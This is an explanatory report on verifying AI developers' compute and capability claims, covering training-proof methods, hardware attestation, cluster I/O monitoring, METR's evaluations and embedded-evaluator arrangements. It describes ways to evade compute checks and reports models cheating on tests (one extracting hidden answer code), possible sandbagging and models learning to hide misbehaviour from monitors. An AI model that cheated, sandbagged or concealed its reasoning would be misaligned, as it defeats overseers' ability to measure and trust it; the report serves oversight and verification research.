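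A tolerance also produces false alarms. In the tests, honest work failed less than 0.5% of the time under fixed conditions, and up to 1.1% of the time when Su and colleagues reused a limit under other conditions. These errors add up over many replays. If each honest segment had an independent 0.5% chance of failing, replaying 45 segments per developer would wrongly flag about 20% of honest developers. A mismatch should therefore lead to a second replay on the same type of chip the developer used, before anyone accuses the developer of lying.

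### A record of every step

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) avoids most of the trouble with different chips by repeating the work on the developer's own machines during training. Liu and Sharma wanted to help scientists show which data a model had learned from, for example that it had not seen a test's questions beforehand.

A program running beside the training code records every step. Each record contains a fingerprint of the weights before and after the step, a code for the other information the training program carries from step to step, and a hash of the data. The program signs each record and links it to the one before. The fingerprint after one step must match the fingerprint before the next, so a developer cannot remove a step from the middle. The program makes a fingerprint by combining each block of weights in a few fixed, random ways and hashing the results, which is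 quick enough to do at every step. A change to the weights would have to alter many of them at once to leave the fingerprint intact.

The program also repeats a random 1% of the steps and compares the results. Each false step has a 1% chance of being caught, so a developer who falsified 300 steps would escape detection about 5% of the time. Afterwards, an outside checker needs only the finished record and can verify it on a single core of an ordinary processor.

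Liu and Sharma tested models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. On the larger models, which they trained on two GPUs, the system increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. It detected added, removed and swapped training data almost every time, in amounts that other researchers have found sufficient to corrupt a model. An older statistical method that they ran for comparison could not reliably detect added data. They also tried to alter a finished model without changing its fingerprint, but could not meaningfully change its behaviour this way.

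The time and memory measurements covered 100 million tokens. At an estimated six operations per parameter per token, the largest model used about 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP, roughly eight million times less than the European threshold. Frontier runs use thousands of chips, divide the model in several ways and restart often after breakdowns, so their overhead could be quite different.

Trust is a greater concern for a regulator. The recording program runs on a machine that the developer controls, and the fast version relies on scrambled code to stop the developer from copying or changing the program. Liu and Sharma say they assume this works. That protection may be enough for a scientific leaderboard, where cheating earns a better ranking, but it looks weak against a developer that could save tens of millions of euros by cheating. Running the program inside secure hardware, with remote attestation,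 would be a sensible improvement, though the relying party would then also have to trust the chip maker.

### Proofs that keep the model secret

A zero-knowledge proof convinces somebody that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For training, the statement might be that certain steps, applied to the starting weights behind one commitment and the data behind another, produce the weights behind a third. The developer publishes the commitments and the proof, and the checker runs a short program that accepts or rejects the proof, often in less than a second. The checker has to trust the mathematics and the program, but not a chip maker, committee or examiner. Because the checker never sees the model or the data, this would answer developers' main objection to inspections, that they expose trade secrets.

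Generating the proof is the hard part. According to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), an earlier system called Kaizen took about 15 minutes to prove a single training step of an image-recognition network with 10 million parameters, and another, ZKAudit, took five and a half minutes per step for a network with 3.5 million. Proofs for light fine-tuning, which trains only a small set of added parameters, are faster to generate. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds per step, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite a system that needed about 250 seconds per step for a model with 13 billion parameters.

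According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that proving a whole training run would multiply the computation by about 500,000. At $2 a chip-hour and 40% utilisation, a run of 10^25 FLOP on H100s costs about $14 million, so proving it would cost about $7 trillion at that multiple. Existing systems also prove a slightly different computation from the one the chips ran, because they first convert the model's numbers into whole-number arithmetic that has no rounding errors.

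Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think they can avoid both problems by proving only a sample of the computation. During training, the developer would publish hashes of the intermediate results in every layer of the model. An auditor would later pick a step and some entries in it, and the developer would repeat the step and prove only that those entries were correct, including their rounding. If 1% of all the entries were wrong, the sampling formula gives a chance of about one in 10^20 that 4,605 randomly chosen entries would include none of the wrong ones. The researchers estimate that the developer's training costs would rise by 2% to 10%, mostly because the run has to be exactly repeatable.

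To support compute thresholds, their design has the developer commit to a maximum, such as 10^25 FLOP, before training. Each proof adds the operations of the latest step to a running total and shows that the total is still below the maximum. The Commission would learn that the run stayed under the threshold without learning the model's size or design.

Nobody has built the system. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think that building it would take about three years and require solving 13 open problems. They consider proving the backward pass, which calculates the gradients, the riskiest of these, and write that nobody has shown such a proof for a million parameters or more. Kaizen seems to contradict this, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues may mean proofs of the chips' actual arithmetic, which Kaizen does not provide.

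The design also covers only dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, and only pre-training at a single site. It does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, such as DeepSeek-V3, or reinforcement learning. In the opening example, it could prove the developer's accurate figure for the main run, but not the amount of compute used for reinforcement learning, which the developer left out.

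A relying party should check what statement any "proof of training" proves before examining the proof itself. *zkLLMPoT* estimates, from tests of separate components, that it can handle models with more than a billion parameters in under a minute. It proves how well a finished model does on text that an auditor has chosen. That may be useful for checking claims about capability, but it doesn't show how much compute was used to train the model.

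### Processors that issue receipts for compute

A simpler idea is to have the hardware count its own operations. In the design by Petrie and colleagues, each AI chip sits in a sealed enclosure with a second, smaller processor, called a guarantee processor. All data and instructions going to or from the AI chip pass through the guarantee processor, so it can sign statements about the work the chip has done. The guarantee processors can then combine their statements into a single claim, such as that training a model took less than a certain number of FLOP.

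If each of 4,000 chips reported 2.1 × 10^21 operations for the main run in the opening example, the total would be 8.4 × 10^24. The checker would not need to know the model's size, the number of tokens or the utilisation, or to repeat any work. If the same processors had also counted the operations for the synthetic text and the reinforcement learning, the receipts for all three activities would come to 1.04 × 10^25. But an operation count alone cannot show that the text went into this particular model, so the processors would also need to track what happened to the text.

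The relying party would have to trust the guarantee processor, its software, the factory that made it and the seal. If somebody tampered with the enclosure, it would erase the key that signs the receipts. Petrie and colleagues want the whole design to be public so that anyone can examine it. They are confident that some version is feasible but expect early ones to be less secure.

This method would take the longest to become available because it requires new hardware in every chip it covers. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that special verification chips would take six to ten years to develop. They have a competing proposal, so they may be pessimistic, but their estimate includes design, testing, manufacturing, certification and installation. Receipts could not cover older chips unless someone found a way to add the enclosure and processor to them, and developers will keep using those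 chips for years.

### Recording what enters and leaves a cluster

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes leaving the AI chips unchanged and putting recording devices on every cable between the data centre and the outside world. The devices would hash all traffic in both directions and send only the hashes to the checker, while the developer would keep the data. Later, the checker would pick some hashes at random, and the developer would have to produce the matching data and show that its declared work explains it.

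For example, if the data is a chatbot's answer, a separate, secure computing facility would run the declared model on the same question and compare the two answers. The checker would learn only whether they match. By the sampling formula, 3,200 checks would give a 96% chance of catching a developer that misreported one record in a thousand.

The design suits parties that do not trust each other's chips. A piece of glass fibre splits the light signal that carries the hashes, so the developer gets a copy of everything the checker receives and can confirm that it contains no secrets. Both sides can inspect the glass under a microscope, which is much easier than inspecting a processor.

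The recording devices are meant to stop a developer from getting a secretly trained model out of the data centre, but they do not directly prevent the training itself. Stopping the model from getting out is hard because a developer could hide information in slight variations in a chatbot's answers. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 200,000 chips working at full capacity could leak about 40 megabits a second this way, enough to extract a one-terabyte model in under three days. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 4,000 chips would need about 23 days to leak the 200-gigabyte model in the opening example. Checkers could prevent most of this leakage if they could reproduce every answer exactly.

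Cankaya and colleagues presented the design at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 but have not tested it on real equipment yet. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. In a working paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya aims for a full system to cost less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. A similar proposal, *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, includes a plan for a prototype.

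The site would also need guards, sensors and inspections to make sure there are no unrecorded cables or radio links. Governments might accept this under a treaty, but it seems excessive for an official checking one company's compute figure, especially since most of the traffic would concern customers' questions.

A developer could also exaggerate how much compute its declared work took. Baker and colleagues give the example of claiming to have run a job more often than it did. The output would be genuine and every replay would match, but the developer could use some of the chip time attributed to that job for something else.

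### Runs that nobody recorded

The last problem, which affects every method, is that verifying one run does not account for compute used outside it. Even if the developer in the opening example attested its machines, let the Commission replay 45 segments, and supplied a perfect proof of its main run, this would only confirm the figure of 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP for that run. The figure would still omit the compute used for synthetic text and reinforcement learning, which brings the model's total over the threshold.

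A server that sends valid reports can still be doing other work, because it can run several isolated programs at once and one program's report does not cover the others. Gloria Z imagines a data centre with 10,000 AI chips, each doing 10^15 operations a second, that appears fully occupied with approved work but secretly diverts 1% of its capacity. In about 100 days, that 1% would do 10^24 operations, a limit that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has proposed for a treaty. To reach the European threshold in a similar time, the developer would have to divert 10%, which is harder to hide.

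Some methods could rule out hidden runs within a limited area. Petrie and colleagues think their processors could show that nobody had ever trained a model above a certain size on a particular set of chips. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes a test that a data centre could pass while serving customers but not while training a frontier model. The test relies on the fact that the work of serving customers splits naturally into separate compartments, while frontier training cannot be split this way. It might still miss the generation of synthetic text in the opening example, which looks very much like serving customers.

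Neither method provides information about chips outside the area it covers. A developer could do its declared run on monitored chips and the rest of its work on older ones, or in a data centre the checker doesn't know about. To look for that work, an official still has to compare the declared compute with all the compute the developer had available. A proof of one run makes that comparison more precise by replacing an estimate of the run's chip time with a verified figure, but it cannot show that the developer did no other run.

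## Relying on statements about what a model can do

Even a perfectly verified compute total would not establish what a model can do, because compute predicts performance only loosely. Developers therefore make separate statements about capability. These are harder to check because a model's performance changes with the instructions, tools and time it is given, whereas the number of operations in a finished training run is fixed.

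### Why a failed test proves little

A developer can show that its model can do something by having the model do it. If the model finds an unknown security hole in a widely used program, an expert can examine the hole without trusting the developer. It is much harder to show that a model cannot do something. The developer can only report that the model failed when somebody tried, and somebody else might succeed with better instructions, more time, other tools or a little extra training. The reliability of such a claim therefore depends on the quality of the elicitation, which is researchers' term for the work of getting a model's best performance.

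A few failed attempts are also weak evidence that a model can't do a task. In November 2025, the nonprofit evaluator METR gave OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max two programming projects that would each take a skilled person more than 20 hours. The model failed all five attempts at each project. A model that succeeded on 45% of independent attempts would still fail five times in a row about 5% of the time. METR would have needed 299 consecutive failures on each project to rule out a success rate above 1% with 95% confidence. Three of the five attempts also used an earlier version of the model. METR sensibly treated these projects only as a supplement to a much larger set of tests.

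An attacker who can try hundreds of times needs only one success, so a 1% success rate may matter a great deal. Even 299 failures would not show how the model would perform with different instructions or better tools.

A model may also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. METR expected that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could fairly easily recognise a METR test. METR found no evidence of sandbagging, but acknowledged that it had no great way to rule sandbagging out.

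### Version, tools, budget and scoring

On a single day in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 test with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software around a model that presents the task, stores what has happened so far and carries out the model's actions. ARC-AGI-3 consists of interactive environments that humans can solve every time. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported both scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

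The 62.7% score came from the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models. The 99.9% score came from a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context during a long task. Both scores are accurate, but they suit different decisions. The first is the better score for comparing Astra with a rival's model. The second may be more relevant to a customer who will run Astra with OpenAI's features, or to an official who wants to know the most the model can do. OpenAI's announcement that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3" is true only with the second harness.

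A developer can mislead readers without falsifying a score if the score belongs to a different version of the model from the one it released. In April 2025, Meta advertised that its new Llama 4 Maverick had reached second place on LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The ranked model was an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation, not the version whose weights it had published. Meta had disclosed this in a note, but many readers thought the ranking described the model they could download. LMArena objected that Meta should have made the difference clearer, and tightened its rules. It later ranked the published version, which came 32nd.

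METR's work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how much the other conditions matter. METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Its main estimate was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR also reported results under other choices.

| Condition | METR's main choice | Estimate under another choice |
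|---|---|---|
| Harness | METR's own | Under 1 hour with OpenAI's Codex harness, on a slightly different set of tasks |
| Budget | 32 million tokens per attempt | Only modestly lower with 5 million |
| Cheating | 14 runs that cheated count as failures | About 3 hours 50 minutes if they count as successes |
| Faulty tasks | Seven problematic tasks stay in | 3 hours 28 minutes without them |
| Cheating and faulty tasks together | As above | About 5 hours 15 minutes |

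A developer could truthfully quote more than five hours for this model to impress customers, or less than one hour to reassure a regulator. METR judged that none of the alternatives would change its conclusion about risk, but a reader who sees only one number in a press release could still be misled.

A relying party should therefore refuse a statement such as "Model A cannot carry out a cyberattack" and ask for something closer to this invented one:

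> Model A, version 1.0, with its refusals switched off, solved none of 40 network-intrusion tasks. It had a command line and internet search, ten attempts at each task, and up to 5 million tokens per attempt. Two outside specialists graded the results and counted partial intrusions as failures.

This claim is much weaker, but it lets an official see what to ask next. The developer did not try fine-tuning the model for the tasks, and some of the model's failures may have been near misses. Switching off refusals is important because a model that refuses to attack a network may still be able to do it, and attackers often find ways around refusals.

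McCaslin, Alaga, Nedungadi and colleagues proposed a standard list of such details in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025). STREAM covers the reports that developers publish about their models, starting with tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The standard grew out of a complaint that these reports often lack the detail an outsider needs to judge how rigorous a test was. A developer following it would explain:

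- how the test relates to a real threat, and what score would cause concern
- how the developer built and graded the test
- which version it tested, and how hard it tried to get the model's best performance
- the results, with their uncertainty
- how people did on the same test, or why there is no such comparison
- how the results led to the developer's conclusion.

The comparison with people needs close scrutiny because "the model scored below experts" could mean below three specialists who each had a week or below 30 students who had an hour. The requirement to state in advance what score would cause concern is also useful, because otherwise a developer can explain away any result.

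STREAM improves what developers write about the tests they report. But a developer could follow it perfectly and still leave out a test that went badly, or fill in the template with false details. An official should therefore still ask for a list of every relevant test the developer ran, and choose some to be repeated.

### What METR had to take on OpenAI's word

An outside evaluator that tests a model through an ordinary interface sees only how the model behaves, so it can't tell whether training taught the model to hide its abilities or whether the developer's own staff get much better results. To address this in its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, METR sent OpenAI a list of questions. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers to this "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading.

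METR used a checklist again for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and published a table of the assumptions it needed and what OpenAI asserted. The last column below adds what would fail if the assertion were false.

| METR's assumption | OpenAI's assertion | What would fail if it were false |
|---|---|---|
| Training gave the model no incentive to hide information or make the evaluation misleading | OpenAI did not artificially suppress relevant capabilities or directly train the model to hide misaligned reasoning | Low scores might reflect suppression, and innocent-looking reasoning would no longer be reassuring |
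| The model was not much better than existing ones at sandbagging or tampering | Its measured capabilities fit the trend in training compute, and OpenAI saw no particular reason to think GPT-5's reasoning was harder to monitor than METR assumed | METR could not rely on experience with older models to judge whether this one had deceived it |
| METR's results matched what OpenAI's researchers knew | OpenAI knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's core results, and had shared any technique or tool known to improve performance drastically | The estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes could be far too low |
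| The model had no unexpectedly easy chance to sabotage evidence gathering, safety or security at OpenAI | OpenAI did not rely on it for critical safety or evaluation work, or let it perform security-critical functions without some human oversight | The model might have tampered with evidence behind OpenAI's other answers |
| The forecast that OpenAI's models would stay below a 20-hour time horizon for six months rested on reasonable assumptions | OpenAI shared confidential information about them | METR's conclusion that further development posed a low risk would lose much of its support |

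METR said it had "not independently verified these statements" and had assumed they were true, so its finding of low risk depended on OpenAI's honesty and knowledge. If each of the five statements had a 95% chance of being true and any errors were unrelated, there would be a 77% chance that all five were true. But errors would probably be related, since a company willing to mislead METR on one point might do so on others, and one badly informed employee could have supplied several answers.

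The wording of the assertions also leaves gaps. OpenAI reported no *direct* training pressure to hide reasoning, but a model can learn to hide things indirectly, such as when training rewards it for results that only a concealed shortcut could achieve. OpenAI also said it had shared techniques known to improve performance *drastically*, so a technique that raised the time horizon from under three hours to four might not have qualified. "Some human oversight" could mean careful review or a quick click. One assertion, as METR summarised it, refers to GPT-5's reasoning rather than that of the model under test. This may be left over from the earlier checklist, but someone examining compute records would question a document that named the wrong model.

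METR looked for its own evidence of sandbagging in 81 records of the model's written reasoning, examining 30 by hand and the rest with an automated monitor. The monitor flagged seven, and human reviewers judged all seven to be false alarms. In an earlier exercise, the monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples. But if OpenAI had trained the model to hide its intentions, the records would have shown no sign of sandbagging even if it had occurred. The check therefore depended on the first assertion in the table and could not independently confirm it.

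METR also had little time. It sent the questions on 5 November and received answers to the most critical ones on the 10th. On the 12th, OpenAI said that a bug might have affected the model METR was testing and that METR should ideally repeat the tests. METR shared a preliminary report with OpenAI two days later.

The checklist was still useful because it let readers see which facts about OpenAI the evaluation depended on, and it put OpenAI on record with specific statements that a whistleblower, a court or a later investigator could show to be false. An auditor would treat these statements much like the letter that management signs, as evidence that is necessary but never enough alone. A regulator copying the checklist should add, for each assertion, the name of a person who knows the facts and answers for it, since the published table doesn't include this.

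It should also arrange for somebody to check the answers. The evidence needed for this is inside OpenAI. The training code would show whether the company rewarded or penalised the model's written reasoning. Internal test results would show whether its staff had got better performance from the model than METR did, and access records would show which systems the model could reach.

### When the evaluator's own measurement fails

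In 2026, METR's tests became less able to support a conclusion without the developer's help. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
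|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | About 11 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tests can reliably measure |

METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but readers of an "independent evaluation" should know that part of its support came from the company being evaluated. OpenAI had also supplied updated answers to key claims from a METR risk questionnaire, so METR relied on the company's statements for facts about the model's development and use as well.

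METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and disclosed incidents of cheating and concealment by the model, reasoning that OpenAI would probably detect worse tendencies too. This is a fair inference about clumsy misbehaviour, but catching it does not show how much skilful misbehaviour went unnoticed. METR recognised this problem and wrote that it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. Without deep access to the developer's internal systems, an evaluator who tests a model just before release cannot tell whether it misbehaves less or hides its misbehaviour better.

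Both of these evaluations took place under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what METR published. METR had an informal understanding that the teams would check only for confidential information, and it reported that they did not change its conclusions. But METR acknowledged that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information, and warned readers not to treat its work as robust formal oversight.

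### A correct conclusion with a weak argument

METR has also reviewed developers' arguments instead of testing models itself. For a 2025 review of a pilot risk report, Anthropic gave METR internal documents, written answers to questions and interviews with key employees. A review in May 2026 covered a harder claim from Anthropic's February risk report, that Claude Opus 4.6 and any less capable Anthropic model posed a very low risk of causing catastrophe by automating research and development in any field.

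METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic relied partly on a survey about how its staff used the model, which METR thought provided little evidence because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic also counted one missing answer as a "no". Its argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research long before it could do all of the work.

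On that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It agreed because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports of the model automating any key field.

A relying party needs both parts of this verdict. If it only wants to know whether Opus 4.6 is dangerous, METR's agreement matters most. If it wants to know whether to trust Anthropic's next risk report, the weak argument matters more, because next time the other evidence may be missing or may contradict Anthropic's conclusion. An official who checks only whether a developer's conclusions turned out to be right will give credit for lucky guesses.

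Anthropic responded by planning changes to the report, and METR published an updated review alongside the original. METR advised readers to use the original because it described the report as first received. Keeping both versions is good practice, because a reader who saw only the corrected report could not tell that it had needed correcting. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR also considered evidence from a previous review that the public could not see in full, including a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that Anthropic had redacted from a report.

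### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match him, with what he called "employee-like access". Later that month, both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between the US government and six technology companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI describes its commitment as independent assessment of its safety controls, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A company could keep such a pledge by commissioning a narrow review, so the terms of each arrangement matter more than the pledge.

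Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* noted in September 2026 that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff. OpenAI announced its own arrangement on 16 November with four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo studies whether models secretly work against their developers, Transluce studies how models behave, and Goodfire studies their inner workings.

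| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four agreed questions on whether models subvert human control and whether anyone would notice | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating |
| Length and staff | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December, with staff whom OpenAI approves |
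| Access | Close to an employee's, except for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI | A handful of models, selected tests and many past transcripts |
| Conversations with staff | Employees may share information as they would with a colleague | Employees whom OpenAI has approved | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved |
| Redaction | Only in narrow categories set in advance | OpenAI may request it for confidential information, including evidence | OpenAI may request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |
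| Right to describe the limits | METR may say whether it thinks the redactions were justified | Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions | Transluce may say if restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

Anthropic gives METR different terms from its other evaluators. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, study a narrow topic and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. Only METR has reached the top tier. Readers therefore learn very little from a statement that "independent evaluators reviewed the model" unless they know the evaluators' tier.

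*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's announcement that METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run to date. METR sets its own priorities within that run and can sample saved copies of the model, records of its training and alerts from OpenAI's monitors. But according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the work would be narrower than METR had proposed. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work.

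*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's, and that Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Anyone relying on Transluce's public report will therefore learn nothing about those models. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. It takes no payment from OpenAI, and its complete findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

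Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. But its evaluators are less independent than bank examiners, because a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators and can decline to renew an agreement. This gives evaluators a reason to avoid conflict with the developer even if they are unpaid. A regulator could remove this pressure by appointing the evaluators itself, as it could with auditors.

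### What the companies withhold, and why

Anthropic says it does not publish everything because some information would help malicious actors and some, such as information about compute and training, is commercially sensitive. An evaluator inside Anthropic might therefore be able to confirm a declared compute figure but not publish it or the records behind it.

Anthropic withholds details of model architecture even from METR because evaluators may also work for its competitors, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. The worry is reasonable, since METR agreed a month later to work inside OpenAI as well. But Anthropic generally tries to share these details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. It also keeps the six evaluators separate from METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo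 because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty. But it agreed not to hide data merely because they were unfavourable, Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports.

The first major test of Anthropic's terms came on 5 November with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said the redacted details were confidential and could help rival developers move faster.

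There are both safety and commercial arguments for these redactions. If Anthropic has found a way to speed up AI research dramatically, publishing it could help other developers do the same, including those with weaker safeguards. The redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and an outsider cannot tell which motive led to a particular redaction. METR reduced this problem by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

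Readers of that assessment have to trust METR's judgement. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain about it, so another competent evaluator might have interpreted it differently. An official should therefore want the unredacted report to go to a second evaluator or to a regulator legally bound to keep it confidential. Under the AI Act, the Commission could at least ask for the report.

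OpenAI's critics object mainly to restrictions on access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She argued that employees matter because they point out what evaluators miss. Mother Jones argued that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over so much. Mowshowitz was glad that the work was happening at all and thought the evaluators were credible, but judged that the terms fell short of Altman's promise.

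OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators, and that evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. The lack of standards explains why terms vary between evaluators, but not why OpenAI offered less than Anthropic had a month earlier, even though it had promised the same.

For a regulator, OpenAI's limits on access are a bigger problem than Anthropic's redactions. A regulator with the right powers can demand evidence that an evaluator saw but could not publish. If limits on access kept the evaluator from seeing the evidence at all, the regulator cannot recover it and may not know what to ask for.

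### When an employee tells the evaluator something

An unusual rule in Apollo's agreement with OpenAI lets Apollo publish information from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally vouches for it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to vouch for the information, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Suppose an OpenAI engineer told Apollo that the company penalised a model during training whenever its written reasoning mentioned cheating. Such a penalty would teach the model to cheat without mentioning it, and its existence would contradict an assertion like the one OpenAI gave METR in 2025. Apollo could look for the penalty in the training code and publish the finding if the code confirmed it. Without access to the code, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI for an attestation.

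The rule has some merit. A single engineer may be mistaken or know only part of what happened, and OpenAI reasonably doesn't want a misunderstanding published as a finding. A formal attestation is also better evidence than a casual remark, since the company would be accountable if it proved false. A published refusal can be informative too, because an evaluator who has just heard something from an employee knows that the company has the information.

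But the refusal is hard to interpret from outside. Apollo could report that OpenAI declined to attest to something relevant to whether training encouraged subversion, without revealing what the engineer described. A reader could not tell whether the reason was a damaging fact, a trade secret, or a simple error. By requesting an attestation, Apollo also reveals to OpenAI what somebody has told it, and with a short list of approved employees, OpenAI might easily guess who. Apollo must also inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who approaches it but isn't on that list. An employee who knows something damaging about the company would therefore have good reason not to tell Apollo.

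METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would reduce this problem. The evaluator could then look for documents that prove what a staff member said, without revealing who said it. A regulator could go further and require the developer to accept or deny each statement within a fixed time, with penalties for false denials.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain its conditions publicly as essential to the pilot. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Apollo might therefore be unable to determine whether the models can act against users, or whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it if they did. Apollo has promised that its two reports will list the questions it could not assess. A relying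 party should read that list before the findings, because a finding of no subversion would mean little if Apollo could not assess the places where subversion was most likely.

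## Cases in which reliance on declarations failed

Apollo knows which questions it could not examine, but the lenders, auditors and inspectors in the following cases thought they had enough evidence, usually because their documents agreed with one another. Ordinary checks, such as asking a buyer about a sale or opening a container, exposed most of the falsehoods, and somebody could have made them much earlier.

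### Two oil sales that never took place

Hin Leong Trading of Singapore was one of Asia's largest oil traders until it collapsed in April 2020. Shortly before the collapse, its employees told HSBC that the company had sold oil to two well-known companies, China Aviation Oil and Unipec. The first sale was supposedly worth $56,065,852.74, according to the charge quoted in *Lim Oon Kuin and another matter v Public Prosecutor* (Hoo, 2026). Hin Leong asked HSBC to discount the sales, which meant paying Hin Leong immediately, minus a fee, and collecting from the buyers later. Hin Leong had invented both sales and supported them with forged or fabricated documents, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Founder of Hin Leong Trading sentenced and jailed for cheating* (2024). HSBC paid out at least $111.7 million.

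HSBC apparently did not ask the two buyers about the sales before paying. It asked them on 20 April 2020, after Hin Leong had admitted it was short of cash. The buyers replied that the transactions had not occurred, and HSBC went to the police the next day, according to the financial news site Caproasia. Comparing the documents with one another would not have helped, because Hin Leong had supplied all of them. The buyers' names probably made the documents more convincing, since both companies were real and creditworthy.

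CNA's *Hin Leong oil tycoon OK Lim gets jail term cut in appeal* reports that the High Court upheld the conviction of Hin Leong's founder, Lim Oon Kuin, in March 2026 but cut his sentence from 17½ years to 13½. He had made restitution on one of the charges. Prosecutors withdrew the other 127 charges in July (Alkhatib, 2026, *Remaining cheating charges against O.K. Lim withdrawn*), so the convictions cover only the dealings with HSBC. Lim and two of his children accepted a civil judgment of $3.5 billion and are now bankrupt, so the company's creditors are unlikely to recover all their money.

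HSBC's mistake is another reason for an official to get usage statements directly from the cloud provider. The official should find the provider's contact details independently, because a forged statement could include a false telephone number.

### Nickel cargoes that contained steel

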